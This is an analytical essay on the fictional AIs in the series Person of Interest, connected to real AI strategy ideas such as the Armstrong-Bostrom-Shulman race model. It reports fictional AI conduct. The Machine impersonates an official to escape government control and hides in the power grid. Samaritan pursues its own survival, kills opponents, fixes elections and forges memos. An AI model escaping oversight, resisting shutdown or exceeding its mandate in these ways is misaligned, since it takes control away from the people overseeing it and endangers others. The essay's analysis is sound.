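# The war between the Machine and Samaritan in Person of Interest

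## What are the Machine and Samaritan, and why are they at war?

*Person of Interest* is an American science-fiction crime drama that CBS broadcast from September 2011 to June 2016, in five seasons and 103 episodes. Jonathan Nolan created it and produced it with Greg Plageman. In the story, the United States government secretly acquired a computer system after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that uses private messages and surveillance cameras to predict violent crime. In most early episodes this system, the Machine, identifies one person in New York, and a few people working outside the law try to prevent a murder. A second system, Samaritan, appears in the third season, and the fourth and fifth seasons follow the war between the two. Nolan recalled in TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses Reflect on the Drama’s Journey* that the network could accept one invisible, all-knowing character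 but grew uneasy at two.

The series calls both the Machine and Samaritan artificial superintelligences (ASIs), meaning systems far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Both depend on the feeds, the live government surveillance data from cameras, phones and records, and much of the plot is about who has access to them.

### The two systems

Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, built the Machine with his friend Nathan Ingram, who sold it to the government for one dollar ("Wolf and Cub"). The Machine classifies the violence it predicts as "relevant" if it is a planned terrorist attack and "irrelevant" if it is an ordinary murder. For a relevant threat, it inserts a Social Security number into an FBI or National Security Agency (NSA) report without indicating where the number came from, according to the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*. It deleted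 its list of irrelevant cases every night. Ingram objected to this and secretly added a back door ("No Good Deed"). After a bombing killed Ingram, Finch reprogrammed the back door so that the Machine would call a payphone and give him the irrelevant numbers ("The Contingency").

In both cases people receive only a number, which doesn't reveal whether its owner will commit the crime or be its victim, so a person has to investigate before anyone acts. No official can order the Machine to spy on a particular person. Finch also coded it to erase its memory every midnight, because he thought letting it evolve beyond its code was an "existential risk humanity cannot afford" ("B.S.O.D.").

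Arthur Claypool, who had studied with Finch and Ingram at MIT, built Samaritan for the government during the same years that they built the Machine, and for the same purpose. He valued its ability to understand what it watched more than the surveillance itself ("Lethe"). No chip of the day could run it at full power, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*, and after 360,000 iterations Claypool got it to run for thirty seconds ("Aletheia"). On 25 February 2005, the day after the Machine went online, officials came to destroy the project. They cited civil liberties, but their real reason was that they now knew the Machine worked ("Lethe"). Claypool saved two tape drives with Samaritan's core code. Years later Finch persuaded him to destroy them, but neither man knew that someone posing as a bank manager had already swapped the real drives and passed them to a private intelligence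 firm, Decima Technologies ("Aletheia").

Decima rebuilt Samaritan as an *open system*, so the people running it can name a target and see what it has found. The Machine supplies only nine digits, while Samaritan displays a person's identity, whereabouts and phone, its own conclusions, and a recommended course of action ("Deus Ex Machina"). As soon as Decima's director, John Greer, had talked a senator into lending him New York's feeds for a 24-hour trial, he directed Samaritan to find Finch ("Death Benefit"). Finch had warned in the same episode that Samaritan had none of the safeguards he had put into the Machine, according to Person of Interest Wiki.

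The idea of a second system came from the history of the atom bomb. In *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, a Gizmodo interview from the middle of the third season, Nolan pointed out that the Americans were not the only people to build the bomb, and said that the writers "couldn't resist the possibility of a second Machine". He also cited the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which an American defence computer discovers that the Soviet Union has one too.

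### The people and organisations

Both systems need people, called *assets*, to act for them in the physical world. The Machine has very few. Finch recruited John Reese, a former soldier and CIA officer who was presumed dead, to do the dangerous part of the work ("Pilot"). Reese forced Lionel Fusco, a corrupt New York detective, to join, and Fusco reformed. Sameen Shaw used to kill terrorists for the government based on the Machine's numbers, without knowing where the numbers came from, until her employers betrayed her. Root, a hacker whose real name is Samantha Groves, began as a villain who kidnapped Finch to reach the Machine ("Firewall"). The Machine later chose her as its "analog interface", the person it speaks to directly.

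The government ran Northern Lights, a secret programme that received the relevant numbers and passed them to a covert army unit, which killed the people they identified. A woman whom the series identifies only as Control ran the operation, and Senator Ross Garrison oversaw it. Neither was an ally of Finch, and Control also disliked Greer. TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, lists her disgust at colleagues willing to do business with him.

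Vigilance, a violent anti-surveillance group led by Peter Collier, leaked documents about Northern Lights, which, according to Person of Interest Wiki, forced Control to close the programme ("Most Likely To..."). The government then had no surveillance system, and Greer had one to offer. The third-season finale, "Deus Ex Machina", reveals that Decima had created and funded Vigilance and recruited Collier, who never knew he was working for Decima. Decima then staged a bombing in Vigilance's name, and Garrison gave Samaritan the feeds.

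Greer is a former officer of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. Person of Interest Wiki describes his firm, Decima, as a private group under the protection of the Chinese military, but Plageman told Gizmodo that Greer regards the nation state as an anachronism and cares only about information and money. The finale makes the claim about information and money look like misdirection.

### What each side wants

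Finch's side has a more modest aim: to keep saving people one at a time and otherwise leave them to their own choices. Finch taught the Machine to count every human life as equally valuable ("If-Then-Else"). On Collier's witness stand, he testifies that the Machine stopped 54 terrorist attacks and saved an estimated 4,000 lives before the government took delivery ("Deus Ex Machina"). Once Samaritan is running, the aim narrows to survival. Root tells Reese, "This was never about winning. It was just about surviving" ("Deus Ex Machina").

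Samaritan has two standing mandates, to eliminate threats to American national security and to eliminate threats to its own survival, and wide latitude in interpreting them ("Panopticon"). The second mandate alone makes an enemy of any rival capable of stopping it. In "Lethe", while Samaritan was still stored on tape, the Machine put the probability of a conflict between them at just over 5 per cent and rising. Samaritan turned its attention to the Machine after the Machine interfered with its fixing of an election in New York ("Prophets").

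Samaritan believes that humanity is greedy and destructive and needs a firm hand, according to *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest*, Gizmodo's review of "The Cold War", the episode in which the two systems talk through human proxies. In ".exe", Samaritan describes its aims more kindly, telling Finch that it does not want to enslave or exterminate anyone, only to arrange the world so that humanity runs efficiently. This assurance deserves some suspicion, because Samaritan was bargaining for its life and had already carried out the Correction, a coordinated killing of people it had classed as disloyal or disruptive ("YHWH").

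Greer wants to be ruled by Samaritan rather than use it to rule others. When it comes online and asks for his commands, he corrects it and asks what its commands are "for us" ("Deus Ex Machina"). The A.V. Club's review of the finale found this the episode's most unsettling moment, since Greer had killed countless people to bring about something that could tell him what to do.

A little earlier in that episode, Greer explains himself to Finch and Collier, both of whom he intends to kill. He predicts that within twenty years life on earth will resemble the Greek myths, with a "pantheon of super-intelligent beings" watching over humanity and meddling in its affairs through human agents. He adds that "the time has come for your god, and mine to do battle" (Person of Interest Wiki, *Deus Ex Machina*). A season earlier, he used the same mythology to recruit a former CIA officer, telling the story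 of the Titans, who ate their children for fear of the new gods and were killed by the one who escaped ("Dead Reckoning").

The speech is half right about the next two seasons. The human agents arrive at once, thousands of them on Samaritan's side. The pantheon Greer predicts does not appear, because Samaritan, the AI he serves, blocks a rival surveillance network and other AI research to prevent more competitors from emerging ("Panopticon", "Nautilus").

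### Timeline

Fans have used the dates and times stamped on the show's surveillance footage to build a chronology. Person of Interest Wiki's *Pre 2011* covers events up to the end of 2010, and the wiki continues the chronology from there.

| Date | Event | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2005 | The Machine officially goes online. | "Wolf and Cub" |
| 25 February 2005 | Ingram sells the Machine for one dollar. The government shuts down Samaritan. | "Wolf and Cub", "Lethe" |
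| 12 July 2009 | Ingram adds his back door. The Machine leaves for its government site later that day. | "No Good Deed" |
| 26 September 2010 | A bombing kills Ingram and injures Finch. | "God Mode" |
| April 2011 | Finch hires Reese. | "Pilot" |
| 1–2 May 2013 | A Decima virus forces the Machine to restart. Finch and Root find that it has moved itself out of the government's hands. | "Zero Day", "God Mode" |
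| 16 April 2014 | Decima activates Samaritan. Root has already installed the *blind spot*, the tampering with seven servers that makes Samaritan ignore seven false identities. | "Deus Ex Machina" |
| 5–6 May 2015 | Samaritan drives the Machine out of the electrical grid, where it was hiding. Finch and Root save its core in a briefcase. | "YHWH" |
| November 2015 | Finch releases ICE-9, a fictional computer virus that destroys Samaritan and the original Machine. | ".exe" |
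| 17 November 2015 | The last copy of Samaritan perishes. A copy of the Machine survives. | "return 0" |

The Machine ran in some form before 2005, and the series counts the Machine's days from 1 January 2002 ("The Contingency"). Fans disagree on exactly when Finch released the virus. Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan* gives 17 November for the whole affair, while the chronology lists the release under "unknown time" and its consequences as well under way by the 16th. Either way, the open war lasted nineteen months.

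### Four terms

Writers on the strategy of advanced AI have names for the positions the two systems are in. The most familiar is *first-mover advantage*, the benefit of acting or arriving before one's rivals. The first café beside a new railway station gets the good corner and the commuters' regular business, and a second café has to win those commuters away. The advantage may be small or temporary, since the newcomer can learn from the first café's mistakes. The Machine had a nine-year start on Samaritan but spent the war in hiding.

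*Decisive strategic advantage* is a much stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He argues that an AI project sufficiently far ahead of its rivals might gain one. Similarly, a chess player with a king and queen against a lone king can force checkmate whatever the opponent does, though she can still throw away the win through carelessness. Being a pawn or two ahead is an ordinary advantage, because good defence may still save the game.

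Bostrom calls what might follow a *singleton*, a world with one decision-maker at the top and no effective rival. A playground with a single teacher on duty works this way. The children invent their games and settle most of their own quarrels, but the teacher has the final say whenever she chooses to step in. A singleton need not be cruel or involve a machine, and a world government could be one.

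In a *multipolar scenario*, by contrast, several advanced AIs, or their owners, hold power at once, and none has full control. Greer's pantheon is an example. If Samaritan had destroyed the Machine and kept any later competitor from appearing, it would have been a singleton.

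## How did Samaritan, switched on nine years later, take the lead?

Samaritan got ahead even though it arrived nine years after the Machine. On the night Decima activated it, Finch was destroying his computers and taking a false name ("Deus Ex Machina").

Claypool got Samaritan working the same day the Machine went online ("Aletheia"). For nearly nine years afterward, Samaritan had no computer to run on, no surveillance data and no official willing to authorize it. Greer then secured all three in about four months.

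### A working program with nothing to run on

Samaritan was one of many surveillance projects that the NSA commissioned after the attacks of September 2001 and shut down in 2005 ("Lethe"). Claypool, who is dying of a brain tumour when Finch finds him, wrongly remembers the NSA closing it a few weeks before he would have finished. In the next episode he opens a safe-deposit box, finds a note in his own handwriting dated February 2005, and works out that he had solved the problem a day before the shutdown ("Aletheia").

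According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Claypool thought Samaritan was "too perfect", so he forced it to delete pieces of its own code. Samaritan then took ten hours to repair itself before its thirty-second run.

The core code fit on two tapes. Fans in a MetaFilter rewatch thread identify them as 800-gigabyte cartridges, which were not on sale in 2005. In the vault, Finch persuades Claypool by telling him that their enemies will use Samaritan to enslave people and asking whether he wants that for his child. Once Greer has the real tapes, he checks that the woman who swapped them has told nobody, then shoots her.

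The hardware takes more effort to get. The NSA is testing a new chip behind a front company, in a laboratory that only fifteen people can enter, one of them a janitor. Finch's team saves the janitor's life, but Decima gets the chip ("Root Path (/)"). In the next episode, six generators disappear from a shipment in Iraq. The head of an energy company has sent them to the United States for Greer, who has him killed too ("Allegiance").

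Decima could not have taken the same short cut with the Machine. According to TV Tropes, Finch gave the government no plans or documentation and encrypted the operating system so that nobody could take it apart and adapt it. This protected the Machine from misuse, but it also left officials relying on a system they could not inspect, direct or replace, which made them willing to consider a supplier who offered a more compliant one.

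### The congressman

By the spring of 2014, Greer had the Samaritan program and part of the computer needed to run it. Vigilance, which he secretly controlled, had ended the Machine's official role by exposing Northern Lights. He still needed politicians to give him access to the government's surveillance feeds.

In "Death Benefit" the Machine gives Finch the number of Roger McCourt, chair of the House Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach a vote. McCourt has no obvious enemies, and his voters know him as an opponent of government surveillance. Finch and Reese abduct him for his own protection, fight off several armed men, and learn that a Decima agent they captured had orders to keep McCourt safe. McCourt's share trades show that he has made a fortune in two weeks on inside tips from Decima. In return, he is rushing through the legislation that will give Samaritan its data.

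Reese then realises that the team itself is the danger to McCourt, and he asks Finch whether the Machine would send them a number so that they would kill that person. Finch admits that it might, if one death would save a vast number of lives. Shaw says that the best way to save lives is to trust the Machine, even if that means killing McCourt. Reese agrees and reminds Finch of friends who died when the team failed to act. Finch tries to persuade McCourt, then to bribe him, but neither works because McCourt sincerely thinks Decima will do the job better than the government. Finch still refuses to kill him. Reese goes into the room with his gun drawn, and when the police arrive they find McCourt alive on the couch.

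McCourt telephones Garrison soon afterwards and promises that the bill will pass smoothly. Root later tells the others that any chance of stopping Samaritan "ended when we didn't kill the congressman" ("Deus Ex Machina"). Because she speaks with the Machine directly and the number came without instructions, her remark is the best evidence of what the Machine wanted.

It is less clear whether she is right about the consequences. Greer had recruited Collier in 2010, four years before he needed McCourt, and could presumably have won over another legislator with stock tips. McCourt's help also didn't secure full access, since the White House still objected two episodes later. But his call came just before the feeds for the New York trial began, and Greer used that trial to capture Finch. Killing McCourt would probably have delayed Samaritan, though the series never establishes for how long. In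 ".exe" the Machine reveals that Samaritan would have come into being even if the Machine had never existed, which suggests that the writers didn't think one death could have prevented it.

### One day of New York

Greer had promised to deliver a terrorist to Garrison in return for the 24-hour trial of Samaritan. The episode "Beta" covers that day, and The A.V. Club noted that it drops Finch's usual opening narration and begins during the test.

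Within four hours Samaritan had found several dozen terrorists, but not Finch. Virgil, Decima's technician, proposed turning on its higher reasoning. Greer told him they did not yet have the hardware, so for the whole trial Samaritan could only watch and follow. It still found a way to Finch through Grace Hendricks, his former fiancée, who had believed him dead since 2010. The Machine saw that she was in danger and sent Reese her number. Reese took her to a police station, but Samaritan traced her there, and Decima's men eventually seized her and exchanged her for Finch.

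The two systems had the same information that day. Root tells Reese and Shaw that "what our machine sees, Samaritan sees". But the Machine gave a name to a handful of fugitives, while Samaritan gave a current location to a company with armed men across the city.

Samaritan went offline when the 24 hours ran out. Greer had a hostage but no lasting access to anything, and Root had stolen seven of his servers from a cargo ship.

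### The staged attack

The trial gave Garrison something to show his colleagues. In "A House Divided", Greer's terms were that Decima would keep control of Samaritan and supply the government with critical information. Garrison objected that the government would give away its feeds and Decima would sell the results back. Greer answered that officials would get everything quickly and cleanly, and that Decima would take the blame for any civil liberties scandal.

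Manuel Rivera, an adviser to the President, still refused, because the President would not risk a second surveillance scandal. Control told him that Northern Lights had stopped an attack near his children's school a year earlier. She then handed him a file warning that Vigilance would carry out something large within 24 hours, and said that they needed Samaritan to prevent it. The warning was accurate, but Control did not know that Greer was behind Vigilance.

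Vigilance blacked out the city that night, kidnapped the officials along with Greer and Finch, and put them on trial before what Collier believed was a worldwide audience. Greer's people had intercepted the broadcast, and only one person saw it ("Deus Ex Machina"). Collier shot Rivera, the one official in the room who had resisted the plan. A large bomb under the building was wired to explode when the electricity came back. Greer watched from a nearby roof as he restored the power and killed the people still inside.

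TVLine's *Person Of Interest Finale Recap* (2014) gives Greer's reason for creating Vigilance: the Machine was working too well. It had prevented so many attacks that politicians had forgotten "how bad things can be", and a new atrocity would remind them. The Machine's secrecy made this easier, because almost nobody who benefited from it knew it existed, so nobody was going to defend it in public. Garrison granted full access to the feeds. With its hardware in place, Samaritan started up with all its reasoning switched on, in a network that Person of Interest Wiki puts at hundreds of data centres worldwide. Root could only add the blind spot that hid seven people from it.

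### Five kinds of advantage

"Ahead" can mean several things here, and Samaritan acquired them at different times.

| Samaritan's position | Time | Data | Hardware | Official permission | Freedom from restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 ("Lethe", "Aletheia") | Level with the Machine | None | Enough for thirty seconds | Withdrawn | Yes, but unused |
| Decima takes the tapes ("Aletheia") | Almost nine years behind | None | None | None | Yes |
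| Chip and generators ("Root Path (/)", "Allegiance") | Nine years behind | None | Partial | None | Yes |
| New York trial ("Death Benefit", "Beta") | Nine years behind | One city, one day | Enough to watch | Temporary | Yes |
| Activation ("Deus Ex Machina") | Nine years behind | All the feeds | Complete | Yes | Yes |

Samaritan never made up the nine years, and it did not need to. It was free of Finch's safeguards from the start, so that alone cannot explain why it overtook the Machine in 2014 and not earlier. While it was stored on a tape in a bank vault, it could do nothing. The lack of restrictions mattered once Samaritan had the hardware and the surveillance feeds, because it could then use everything it had while the Machine still held back. Government permission contributed most to this change, since it gave Samaritan access to the feeds.

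### When being first helps

Economists and management scholars have studied this pattern in ordinary markets. In a 1988 paper that later work still builds on, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced first-mover advantage to three sources: learning faster than rivals, seizing scarce assets before rivals arrive, and winning customers who would find it costly to switch.

The Machine got little from any of these. It had years to learn, but for much of that time Finch's code erased its memory every midnight. The scarce asset was the government's data, which the Machine could use but did not own, so a senator could give the same data to someone else. Switching was also easy, because officials received only a nine-digit number and had built no habits around the Machine that a rival would have had to break.

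Lieberman and Montgomery also listed the ways a latecomer profits, and Decima used most of them. It got a free ride on the NSA's spending, which had paid for both Claypool's research and the chip. Technology had changed, and a processor now existed that could run a design from 2005. Its customers' wishes had changed too, because the leaks had made them value deniability more. Pioneers are often slow to change what made them successful, and Finch, for good moral reasons, would not change the Machine at all.

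Later entrants often overtake pioneers in consumer markets. In a 1993 study, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis examined historical records on some 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of market pioneers failed. The companies that became early leaders had entered an average of thirteen years after the pioneer, so Samaritan's nine-year delay would not have been unusual. The comparison is limited, because Samaritan could hunt down the Machine's staff, which companies cannot do to their competitors. Being first helps most when the leader can use its position to keep others out. In 2005 the government did this for the Machine by closing the competing projects, but it missed the Samaritan drives that Claypool had stored in a bank.

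### A race in which safety costs speed

Finch gave up some of the Machine's power for safety, but Greer did not do the same with Samaritan. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzes what happens when teams competing to build the first powerful AI face this choice.

In the model, each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e*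 = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.6, that each knows both figures, and that *e* = 1. If A takes every precaution, its score is −0.2, and B can beat it with any safety level below 0.8. So A trims its precautions and B trims further, until A reaches a safety level of 0.2. A's score is then 0.6, which B could match only by dropping safety altogether and making disaster certain. A wins, and its AI has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If the teams disliked each other half as much (*e* = 0.5), A could stop at 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60 per cent.

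Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, and compared different states of knowledge. Suppose no team knows even its own capability, and all *n* teams are at safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The same reduction makes its own AI that much riskier, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, the safety level is one half.

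Their formulas yield these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

An extra team raises the risk here, while less enmity and a higher *µ* lower it. A higher *µ* makes skill count for more and corner-cutting for less. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because teams that do know can tell when they are in danger of losing and take risks to avoid it.

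Finch and Claypool's situation in 2005 was close to the safest case. They were old friends, and neither knew the other was building such a system. In 2014, Greer knew about the Machine and the limits Finch had put on it, intended to destroy the Machine, and took no precautions, roughly as one would expect from the model.

It fits less well in other respects. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be overwhelmingly powerful, so their race ends when somebody finishes. Finch finished first, but his restrictions left the Machine so limited that a second system was still worth building. His precautions held the Machine back every day it ran, whereas in the model safety holds a team back only during development. The characters also disagree on what counts as a disaster, since Greer wanted the outcome that Finch feared.

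A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised another objection, that teams may need some safety for their AI to work at all in the real world, which would give them a selfish reason to keep some. This seems right for faults that embarrass the developer at once, such as an AI that ignores its instructions. It is less reassuring about faults that show only after the system has gained power. Samaritan, for example, performed perfectly in its New York trial. Armstrong and colleagues republished the model in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

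### Government data then, chips now

Access to the feeds decides the contest in *Person of Interest* because both systems exist to watch people, and even a brilliant program can't do that without live data. Companies that build general-purpose AI mostly use data earlier, to train a model, and much of that text comes from the public web, where their competitors can collect it too. Exclusive data still matters, and developers pay for expert-written material and learn from their own users. But in 2025 and 2026, computing power has separated the leading developers from the rest more sharply than data has.

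The series is more realistic about hardware than its plot about the feeds suggests. Samaritan spent nine years waiting for a chip, and a lack of hardware held it back even during the trial. Electricity has since become a real limit on how fast companies can build data centres, so the missing generators seem less like a detour than they did in 2014. The series also realistically shows a program small enough to steal that needs a computer too large to hide. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published its V3 model in December 2024. At about 700 gigabytes, V3 would fit on one of Claypool's cartridges, but DeepSeek says training it took 2,048 specialised chips running for about two months.

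That case is also evidence that chips are not the whole explanation. Through clever engineering, DeepSeek came close to far more expensive American models while using chips that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with American export rules. Skilled people can make up for some missing hardware, which is why the largest companies compete hard to hire them. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered individual researchers packages worth more than 100 million dollars. Greer, by contrast, had a technician or two and Claypool's finished work, and the series gives little sense of how many experts it would take to rebuild such a system from a pair of tapes.

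State backing matters both in the show and in real life, though governments now give it in other forms. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. Governments also influence who gets land, power and large contracts. A modern Greer would still want a friendly senator, but he would probably seek help with a power plant or an export licence before access to camera footage.

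### Should a government back one project?

The fictional government does so twice, in 2005 when it keeps the Machine and closes everything else, and in 2014 when it gives its feeds to Decima alone. Real advisers have made similar proposals. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work.

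Supporters argue that one project could pool the chips and researchers that rival companies now divide between them, and could guard its work better than several firms with ordinary corporate security. The theft of Claypool's tapes illustrates the security risk. The race model also supports the argument that a single project would be safer, because a team with no close competitor has less reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues say that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

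Opponents worry about how the project affects everyone outside it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would alarm rival states and invite countermeasures, since those states would not accept one country gaining permanent superiority. The race model can also represent this worry. With three teams, moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5), *µ* = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If two of the teams merge into a national champion that the remaining rival fears twice as much (*e* = 1), the chance rises to 50 per cent. Merging teams makes the race safer only if it doesn't make the remaining teams much more hostile.

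The other objection is that a single project concentrates power inside the country. Competing companies can expose one another's failures, and customers who distrust one can switch to another. Closing the other projects in 2005 left the government with a single system that it did not understand, and when scandal ended Northern Lights, Greer had the only replacement. Garrison's contract made the problem worse, because he left Decima in control and saw the chance to deny responsibility as a benefit. A public project under independent inspection might avoid this concentration of power.

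The case for one project depends on whether the government can still refuse it after the launch. During the New York trial it could, and Samaritan went offline as soon as the feeds stopped. Garrison did not ask for a time limit like the trial's when he granted full access.

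## How did the weaker side survive for nineteen months?

At the start of the fourth season, Samaritan had almost everything it needed for this kind of war, while the Machine had a handful of people, no official standing, and a location that even Finch could not find.

| Resource | Samaritan | The Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds | All of the government's, by official grant ("Deus Ex Machina") | No official access since the government cut its link ("Most Likely To..."), though it still sees enough to send numbers |
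| Servers | Its own data centres around the world | Boxes hidden in the American power grid ("YHWH") |
| Money | Decima's funds and the companies it buys | Front companies, and cash taken from a gang ("Wingman") |
| Assets | Thousands, among them trained killers and people who don't know whom they work for | Five regulars, Root's three hackers and a few occasional helpers |
| Legal cover | A secret government contract; it also forges official memos ("YHWH") | None, though Reese carries a detective's badge under a false name ("Panopticon") |
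| Freedom to kill | No limit that it respects | Finch's rule that every life counts equally, which his own people sometimes break |

The Machine's side had far less money than Samaritan's. Finch and Root paid for their work with cash they found in a gang's weapons store ("Wingman"). A few episodes later, a governor whose election Samaritan had fixed gave 12 million dollars to a charity that planned to hand every New York pupil a tablet. Finch and Root believed the tablets ran Samaritan's software, and they planted a virus that ended up destroying the charity's building ("Honor Among Thieves").

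Samaritan, however, had the harder job. It had to find five people in a city of more than eight million, while those five only had to stay hidden. Its power also came mostly from watching, so anything that disrupted its surveillance hurt it badly.

### Seven ordinary lives

Root's hackers altered the seven servers she had stolen, and she and Shaw installed them in Samaritan's New Jersey data centre before Greer switched the AI on. According to Person of Interest Wiki, each server made Samaritan ignore one false identity. Finch, Reese, Shaw and Root took four of the identities, and the hackers, Daniel Casey, Jason Greenfield and Daizo, took the other three. Fusco got none and kept his own name.

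Samaritan still recorded all seven people on camera, but it could not tell that the professor crossing the road was the fugitive Harold Finch, so it accepted his false name and ignored him. As Root put it, "the only way to disappear is to appear" ("Deus Ex Machina"). Each of them therefore needed a job and habits to suit the name. Finch taught at a university, Reese joined a homicide squad, and Shaw sold cosmetics in a department store.

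The servers did not hide the group's conversations or meeting places. The Machine's first number of the season belonged to Ali Hasan, whose private telephone network, built from old television antennas, let the group make calls that Samaritan could not trace. The Machine also led Finch to an abandoned subway station, which became the group's base ("Panopticon").

Shaw's cover failed first. While chasing a stolen virus, she ran into Devon Grice, a government agent she had once trained. He let her go and deleted the security video, but Samaritan recovered the file and began to repair it ("Honor Among Thieves"). The repaired image was too blurred for Samaritan to identify her, so it identified the thief who had been with her instead ("Point of Origin").

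Samaritan then gave the search to a human agent, Martine Rousseau. She questioned the thief's last associate, tortured another criminal who knew Shaw, and walked into the department store, where she and Shaw recognised each other at once. Root's changes to Samaritan kept it from identifying Shaw by her face, but Martine had relied on witnesses. With Root's help, Shaw escaped the gunfight that followed. Afterwards Greer and Martine worked out that Samaritan had a blind spot and that the Machine was responsible for it ("The Devil You Know").

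Oddly, this did not end the protection, and Finch, Reese and Root kept their covers for months. One reason may be that a system cannot easily search for something its own searches leave out. Greer's staff could have checked Samaritan's view of New York against independent records, such as payrolls, or inspected the servers one by one. The series never shows them trying, which seems to me a weak point in the plot, since Greer had the staff and the motive.

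Finch's cover as a professor named Harold Whistler lasted more than a season longer than Shaw's. It failed after he visited a café where he and Grace used to go ("The Day the World Went Away"). Samaritan already knew about Grace from its New York trial, so it presumably connected the café to him. Its operatives came for Finch, and Root died protecting him, as did Carl Elias, a crime boss the group had been sheltering (Person of Interest Wiki).

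### A home in the power lines

The blind spot hid people. The Machine itself needed somewhere to run, and it had arranged that a year before Samaritan came online.

After the Decima virus allowed Finch to set it free, the Machine impersonated a senior official to confirm an order for its own removal. It then left its government site node by node over five weeks ("God Mode"). Under the name of Ernest Thornhill, an executive who existed only on paper, it had already hired office staff who didn't know what they were working for to type back the memories that Finch's code erased every midnight ("Zero Day"). A second company, Thornhill Utilities, now installed and maintained boxes along the country's power lines. The boxes exchanged signals through unused capacity in the copper wires. Staff were ordered not to look inside, and one who did disappeared, according to Person of Interest Wiki.

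This is partly realistic, since electricity companies do send data along power lines, for instance to read meters. Transformers block much of the signal, so a real network needs relays at intervals, which the boxes could be. But the wires could only carry messages, so the computing had to happen inside the boxes, and viewers never learn how much each one could do.

Spreading a system out protects it against the loss of any one part. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a communications network with about three times the minimum number of links could survive the destruction of a large share of its stations. The Machine was protected in the same way, so a raid on even a hundred of its boxes would not have destroyed it.

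Samaritan searched for the Machine for much of the season without finding it. In "Search and Destroy" it took over the entrepreneur Sulaiman Khan's antivirus software to look for the Machine, and framed him for embezzlement. Antivirus software suited the search because it inspects files on a great many computers, but it would have been much less useful against code running in private boxes on the power network. Khan asked to look Samaritan in the eyes, and Greer shot him.

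The Machine stayed hidden until it gave up its own location in exchange for the lives of Finch and Root ("Asylum"). Samaritan then sent surges and brownouts through the grid, starting on the West Coast and moving across the country, which destroyed the boxes. According to Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Machine Shows Its True Superpower*, the Machine retreated to the eastern states and finally to New York alone. Person of Interest Wiki's *YHWH* places its last refuge in an electrical substation in Brooklyn, where Samaritan cornered it, but elsewhere the wiki calls it a telephone substation.

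Baran's calculation does not apply to this kind of attack because it assumes that an enemy destroys stations one at a time, or at least has to aim at each. The Machine's boxes were thousands of kilometres apart but all drew on the same electricity supply, so Samaritan could destroy them through the supply without opening any of them.

### A few friends and many strangers

Finch's group stayed small on purpose. Secrecy quickly gets harder as a group grows. If each member had a 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 23 per cent for a group of five (1 − 0.95⁵) and 92 per cent for a group of fifty. In practice the risks are not independent, because one captured member can lead the enemy to the rest, which makes a large group even more fragile.

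The Machine also communicated very little. Root had been in constant contact with it through a cochlear implant, according to Fanlore's *Root (Person of Interest)*. After Samaritan's activation it stopped talking to her, which left her frightened and without guidance ("Prophets"). It still sent the numbers, but presumably judged that Samaritan might trace any extra message.

The Machine also used people outside this core who knew almost nothing. Harper Rose, a swindler whose number had come up, received text messages from "Thornhill" and negotiated an end to an armed standoff ("Skip"). In the season finale, the Machine sent her to help Fusco, whom the gang leader Dominic was holding captive ("YHWH").

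Finch and Reese refused to tell Fusco about Samaritan, although he regularly worked with them, and for a long time this protected him. When Martine came to him posing as a drug enforcement agent, he saw through the disguise and gave her a false lead, and he knew no secrets to let slip ("The Devil You Know"). Later a Samaritan sniper killed Dominic, and investigators questioned Fusco about the shooting. An official report then cleared him by claiming he had fired in self-defence, and Reese persuaded him to go along with it. A detective who kept asking questions about the report died of a heart attack ("B.S.O.D.").

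But keeping Fusco uninformed did not stop him from investigating on his own. *Person of Interest 5x05* (2016), a blogger's recap, notes that by "ShotSeeker" Samaritan had raised his rating from "potential disruptor" to "potential obstructionist". Person of Interest Wiki's *ShotSeeker* criticises the group for handicapping itself by leaving him out. I think that is fair by this stage, since he was taking the same risks as an informed member without knowing what they knew.

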